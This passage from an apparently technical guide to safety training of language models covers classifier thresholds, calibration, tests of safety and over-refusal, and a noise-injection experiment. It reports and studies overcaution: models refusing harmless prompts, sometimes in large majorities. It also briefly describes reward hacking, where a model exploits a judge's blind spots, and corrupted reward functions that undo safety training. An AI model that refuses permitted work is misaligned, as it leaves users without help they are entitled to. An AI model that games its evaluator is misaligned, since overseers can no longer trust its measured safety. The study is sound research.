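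Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) found in *Bait* that a corrupt reward function that favours harmful answers can undo a model's safety training, and that testing the reward function on known harmful answers can reveal the problem. The same test is useful for reward functions that are wrong by accident.

### Choosing thresholds by cost

Most classifiers output a probability, and developers choose the threshold above which an item counts as harmful. Hu compares classifiers with a simple cost formula:

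R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

Here π is the share of items that are harmful, FA is the false-positive rate, Miss is the false-negative rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With 5% harmful items and λ = 10, GPT-4.1 mini has a weighted error of 0.18 and Gemma-2-9B has 0.30. Gemma misses much less harm, but at this share of harmful items its false alarms give it the higher weighted error unless λ is above about 23. If half of the items are harmful and λ is still 10, Gemma is clearly better, at 0.51 compared with 1.27.

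The same losses determine the best threshold for a single classifier. If an item is harmful with probability p, leaving it unflagged has an expected loss of pλ, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Flagging has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and about 9% when a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag.

Each use of the classifier needs its own threshold λ. A filter on a large dataset can have a low threshold, because good examples it wrongly removes are easy to replace. A penalty on flagged text needs a high threshold, such as Wang and colleagues' 0.99, because false alarms teach the model to avoid good answers. A flag that loosens the constraint can also have a low threshold if the reward is reliable on harmless prompts.

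These thresholds work only if the probabilities are accurate, and all six of the main general-purpose models in Hu's study were overconfident. Dividing a model's log-odds by a single constant, called the temperature, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9. With a temperature of 4, a reported probability of 99% becomes 76%, and 1% becomes 24%. The item originally at 1% would now be flagged at a threshold of 9%, though no decision would change at a threshold of 50%.

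### Graded flags and human review

Graded flags limit the damage from mistakes the classifier makes when it is uncertain. With the smooth formula for β(x) from the previous section, a dangerous prompt with a score of 0.4 gets β = 0.57, and the model answers it safely 78% of the time in the 90–10 example. A yes-or-no flag with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the prompt, and the model would answer it safely 45% of the time. If a harmless prompt has a score of 0.6 and a wrong reward, the model refuses it 53% of the time with the graded flag and 86% of the time with the yes-or-no flag.

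Graded scores also did better in experiments. With the less accurate guard model, safety fell far less under dynamic safety shaping than under filtering. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result in maths, where only 25% to 39% of the answers a checker approved were correct. Using its verdicts to adjust the weight of each answer improved training in all 15 comparisons, while using them as a strict filter made training worse.

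Graded flags don't help with confident mistakes. A dangerous prompt with a score of 0.01 gets almost the same β as a harmless prompt. An overconfident classifier gives most items scores near 0 or 1, so its graded flags behave much like yes-or-no flags until developers correct the probabilities.

Human reviewers can help most near the threshold, where the classifier is least certain. Hu calculated that if people took over the half of the items with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest would fall from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, which makes more of its mistakes with high confidence. Reviewing half of a large dataset would be expensive, so most teams would have to choose a narrower band around the threshold. Prompts on which the flag and the reward disagree are also good candidates for review, provided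 that the two come from separate models.

Reviewing responses near the threshold won't find harmful ones that the classifier scored very low, so people also have to read some of those low-scoring responses. In the base-rate example, a reviewer would have to read about 180 random unflagged responses to find one that is harmful. Reviewers would find harmful responses faster by sampling more heavily from the topics and styles where the classifier missed harmful responses in the clean set.

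## Testing safety and over-refusal after training

A model can rank every test pair correctly and still write harmful answers, so developers have to test the text it produces. The same plan works for any of the training methods:

| Test | What to use | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean held-out set | Prompts from the same source as the training data, with carefully checked labels | Harmful responses and needless refusals |
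| Unfamiliar harmful prompts | Topics, writing styles and attacks missing from the training data | Harmful responses, by topic |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | At least two public sets that played no part in training | Full and partial refusals |
| General ability | Knowledge, maths, coding and ordinary requests | Change from the starting model, including refusals and incoherent answers |
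| Repeated training | The same recipe with three to five random seeds | Average and spread of every result above |

The held-out set should share no prompts or close paraphrases with the training data. It must also be separate from the clean set that developers used to estimate flip rates or choose thresholds, because otherwise a method can score higher by fitting those particular examples.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026) ran a fairly complete version of this plan. They used 938 harmful prompts from five sets, five sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, five multiple-choice tests and a comparison of response quality. They had also used one of the harmless sets, XSTest, in training, so the other four are better evidence about over-refusal.

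Developers who have trained on the public over-refusal sets can generate new prompts for testing. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary search to find harmless instructions that models refuse. *FalseReject* (2025) provides separate training and test sets for over-refusal.

Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that gives no harmful answers to 200 prompts could still give them about 1.5% of the time. Results also vary between training runs, and testing on more prompts won't reduce that variation. The 95% confidence interval for the average across runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way with three seeds and about 1.2 with five.

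### Why safety and over-refusal belong together

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of harmful prompts. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes two models that reached a 0% attack success rate this way. The problem appeared only when the models were tested on ordinary instructions, which they refused too.

Combining the two rates into one score can also hide the problem. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3 that had its safety training removed. It answered 83% of harmful prompts and refused 7% of harmless ones, averaged over several test sets. After they trained it on refusals and about 22,000 ordinary examples, it answered 0.5% of harmful prompts but refused 90% of harmless ones. The two error rates add up to about 90 points both before and after training, so their sum barely distinguishes an unsafe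 model from a nearly useless one.

Tests of general ability can't replace an over-refusal test, because a model could keep its maths score and still refuse most medical questions. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) argues that general tests can't detect blanket refusal, since even a very cautious model answers plain maths and knowledge questions. However, the model Xue and colleagues trained refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, so these tests can detect some extreme cases.

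The same paper compares two methods fairly by matching them on safety before testing them on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because popular models tend to refuse them. One method's model refused 66% of the prompts and the other's refused almost all. The starting model already refused 53%, so the first method added 13 percentage points. Because these prompts are unusually hard, the 66% rate doesn't show how often the model would refuse ordinary users.

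*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of released models, found that a model's over-refusal rate barely predicts how often it complies with harmful requests. Within training, however, Lu and colleagues found that refusals of harmful and harmless-but-suspicious prompts rose together. These findings are compatible because released models differ in their data and methods, while within a single run the same examples affect both rates. Developers therefore can't infer one rate from the other, but should expect a run that raises safety to raise over-refusal as well. Testing several checkpoints or constraint strengths shows whether a new method improves the trade-off or only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

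### Why refusals spread to harmless prompts

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three refused more than 20% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

They explain this through the similarity of the models' gradients. Let g(x) be the gradient of the log-probability of refusing prompt x, and η the learning rate. After one training step on a refusal of x, the log-probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes by approximately

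η · g(x) · g(x′)

Training a model to refuse a question about killing a person also teaches it to refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" if the two questions have similar gradients. Lu and colleagues measured a related similarity between 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, and found that it stayed high throughout training.

Chen and Hong (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, likewise found that the gradients favour refusing such prompts over answering them, even when every safety label is correct. Like Tran and colleagues' results, this suggests that cleaner labels alone won't prevent over-refusal.

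Lu and colleagues address this by training the model to separate the two kinds of prompt internally before safety training begins. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of OR-Bench prompts answered from 34% to 71%, while safety fell from 95% to 94%. However, it lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on one knowledge test from 45% to 39%.

Repetitive refusals in the training data may also cause over-refusal. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that false refusals rose from 63% to 84% as the share of safety examples in training rose from 0% to 40%. In one of the safety datasets they examined, only 4.8% of two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data.

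The trend is more credible than the exact rates, because a 63% false-refusal rate without any safety examples is strange. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, since adding safety examples also increased the number of refusals. Liu, Zhou and colleagues then added a loss term on the model's internal activity, and the model answered 86% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 51%. They describe the term as penalising activity concentrated in a few directions, but their formula rewards it, so the improvement doesn't confirm their explanation.

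Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran a cleaner test of refusal wording. They kept the same 256 harmful training prompts and changed only the responses. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training responses | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless OKTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (two sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 41% | 2%, 2% |
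| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4%, 5% |

Removing the stock phrase greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased harmful answers on one of the two sets. This is good evidence that the phrase contributes to over-refusal. Varying it may not be enough, though. Two models in *Safety Offset Learning* refused indiscriminately, and one of them had learned from 154 different refusals, although most of its examples used the same one.

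Models can also learn to refuse prompts because they contain harmless wording that appeared in harmful training prompts. Xue and colleagues rewrote harmful training prompts to remove the harm, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. The model refused 4% of the rewritten prompts before training and 71% after training on refusals mixed with ordinary examples. Replacing the 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 based on these rewritten prompts cut average over-refusal from 90% to 29%, while harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 4.4%.

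Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords, as Lu and colleagues did on the harmless prompts. That method would fail on the models Kim and Kim trained to give reasons only, because those models can decline without saying "sorry". Kim and Kim instead used a language model as a judge and counted partial refusals as failures to help. The judge's verdicts agreed well with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

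### When the judge shares the classifier's blind spots

If the same classifier labels the training data and tests the final model, the test is likely to miss the same kinds of harm that the labels missed. A different classifier may miss them too if it was trained on similar data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that in two datasets used to train guard models, responses to harmful prompts that contain refusal phrases are almost always labelled "harmless". Guard models can learn to associate these phrases with that label, so adding one to a harmful response can lead them to label it harmless.

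Safety training makes this shortcut particularly misleading, because it teaches models to write refusal phrases. Suppose 20% of a model's responses are harmful both before and after training. If the judge detects 90% of the harmful responses before training and 50% after, the measured rate falls from 18% to 10% even though the actual rate hasn't changed.

Even the best automatic judges can miss many unsafe responses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven judges on 35,508 responses to disguised requests in Chinese, and the best caught 64% of the unsafe responses. Counting Qwen3Guard's uncertain ("disputed") verdicts as unsafe raised the share of unsafe responses it caught from 45% to 60%, but raised false alarms from 7% to 15%.

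Judges can also overstate harm. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. The responses were to harmful prompts, and most were produced by attacks. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses. Their accuracy on a normal test would be higher, because this sample leaves out the plain refusals that are easiest to judge.

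Every response is therefore worth saving and scoring with several judges. *REFLECTOR* (2026) did this with four judges. On one type of attack, the strictest rated 5.4% of the responses unsafe and the most lenient 0.85%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) used five judges, none of them involved in training, to score two versions of a model on five benchmarks. The version trained on rewards from an outside judge ranked below the top two in 9 of 25 comparisons, while the version trained on rewards from its own checks never did. The first version may have partly learned to produce what its particular judge approves.

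*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that judges can agree without being accurate, because language models can share preferences. People need to check a sample without knowing which model wrote each response or what the judge decided. *SARSteer* (2025) reports such a check on 500 responses from audio-language models. The judge flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones, so the unsafe share was 45% by its labels and 37% by human labels. The prevalence correction from the audit can remove this kind of bias, but developers need separate error rates for each trained model, since training can change which mistakes the judge makes.

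### Incoherent answers

Training can also damage a model so badly that its answers make no sense, and judges handle such text unpredictably. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks, then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. Some models trained on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions answered these prompts with a single letter or word.

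Llama Guard 3 rated many broken answers unsafe. For example, it flagged the reply "FALSE" to a user who had asked for help destroying evidence of a murder. Qwen-8B's measured harm rate rose from 7% to 36% after training on multiple-choice science questions, and some of that increase probably reflects broken answers.

A judge that scores responses on whether they help with the harmful request will probably pass nonsense as safe, so a broken model could get an excellent safety score. A keyword search for refusals would count the same nonsense as compliance.

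Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text low probability. Perplexity can miss answers that repeat one phrase, because repetition is easy to predict, so people should read some answers too. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) counts a response as harmful only if the judge flags it and it is coherent, then checks the main conclusions with a second judge. Incoherent answers should be counted separately, because this rule would otherwise make a broken model look safe.

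The choice of prompts can also change the result of a safety test. After training on maths problems, Llama-8B was safer than its starting model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

### A noise-injection experiment

Before trusting a method on data with unknown errors, developers can add known errors to clean data and see how well the method copes. Published flip-rate tests mostly use random flips, or flips that follow a rule the method can learn, and they seldom measure over-refusal. A more demanding experiment would go as follows:

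1. Collect pairs with checked labels. Use harmful prompts with one safe and one harmful response, and harmless prompts with a helpful answer and a needless refusal.
2. Reverse 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels at random, as Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) did in *PLC-DPO*.
3. Make a second set of corrupted copies with the flips concentrated in borderline pairs.
4. Repeat both patterns with flips only on harmful prompts, then only on harmless ones.
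5. Train every method on identical corrupted copies, with several seeds.
6. Run the full test plan on each model, using clean test labels.

For step 3, each pair's label can be flipped with probability σ(−d/t), where d is the gap between people's average ratings of the two responses and t controls the noise. With t = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the lower-rated response. Flips are most common where the ratings are close, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies the same principle to labels that compare the strength of two preferences. The ratings should come from a source that the method being tested can't access.

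Each copy of the dataset with flipped labels on borderline pairs needs a matching copy with the same number of flips placed at random. If a fifth of the pairs are borderline and all the flips fall there, an overall flip rate of 10% flips half of the borderline labels, which makes them random. At higher rates, most of those labels would be wrong, and no method could recover the correct ones without outside information.

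Step 4 separates two kinds of damage. Flipped labels on harmful prompts teach the model to give harmful answers, and flipped labels on harmless prompts teach it to refuse. For methods that use a safety label on each response, the equivalent is to change only "unsafe" labels to "safe" in one test and only "safe" labels to "unsafe" in another. Qu and colleagues' theory has a separate flip rate for each direction, but they tested only random flips. Training every method on the same corrupted copy, as Cho and colleagues did at each flip rate, prevents one method from getting easier data by luck.

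The essential baseline is plain filtering, which drops pairs whose labels conflict with a safety classifier and trains on the rest with ordinary DPO. The gap between ordinary DPO trained on all the corrupted data and on the original clean data shows how much performance a method could recover. Developers should tune every method with the same effort and without using the true flip rate.

Adding pairs in which both responses are harmful is also worthwhile, since these are far more common than flips in PKU-SafeRLHF. In a similar test on general data, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of pairs with ties, and their method's lead over ordinary DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

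The flip experiment shows why multiple seeds and larger test sets are needed. On 80 prompts, the method's win rate rose from 65.6% to 71.3% when the flip rate went from 10% to 20%. More noise is unlikely to have helped, and sampling error on 80 prompts is about five percentage points.

The experiment needs 216 training runs on corrupted data to cover every combination of four rates, two patterns, three choices of where to flip labels (all prompts, only harmful ones or only harmless ones), three methods and three seeds. A team could run it on a small model first and repeat only the most informative settings at full size. A complicated method is worth using if, on borderline flips, it leads to less harmful compliance than plain filtering at the same over-refusal rate, or less over-refusal at the same level of safety.

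### What different failures point to

The pattern of results suggests which earlier choice to examine first:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance up, over-refusal steady or down | Harmful responses labelled as preferred, or a tight constraint to harmful data | The classifier's misses, helpfulness labels used as safety labels, and β in flagged contexts |
| Over-refusal up, harmful compliance down | Stock refusals, false alarms, or a reward that favours refusing | Refusal wording, harmless examples close to the harmful ones, and the reward on wrongly flagged prompts |
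| Both up | Errors in both directions on borderline prompts, or a model that has learned topics instead of intent | Labels on borderline pairs, and whether one flip rate was used for all of them |
| General ability down | Too weak a constraint on ordinary prompts, too much training, or too little general data | β in unflagged contexts, earlier checkpoints and the data mix |
| Safe on familiar prompts, harmful on new ones | A kind of harm missing from the data or the labelling policy | Topic counts before and after filtering |
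| Safe according to the training classifier, harmful according to people | A model that exploits the classifier's blind spots | The classifier's misses, grouped by style |
| Large differences between seeds | A few pairs with too much influence, or a loss correction with high variance | The largest example weights, and the estimated flip rate |

These are starting points, because different faults can produce the same symptom. Developers should first have people read some of the failed responses, since an apparent rise in harm may come from incoherent text. They can then change one choice, such as the refusal wording or β in flagged contexts, and retrain with the same seeds. If the symptom doesn't shrink by more than the usual variation between runs, the cause is probably something else.
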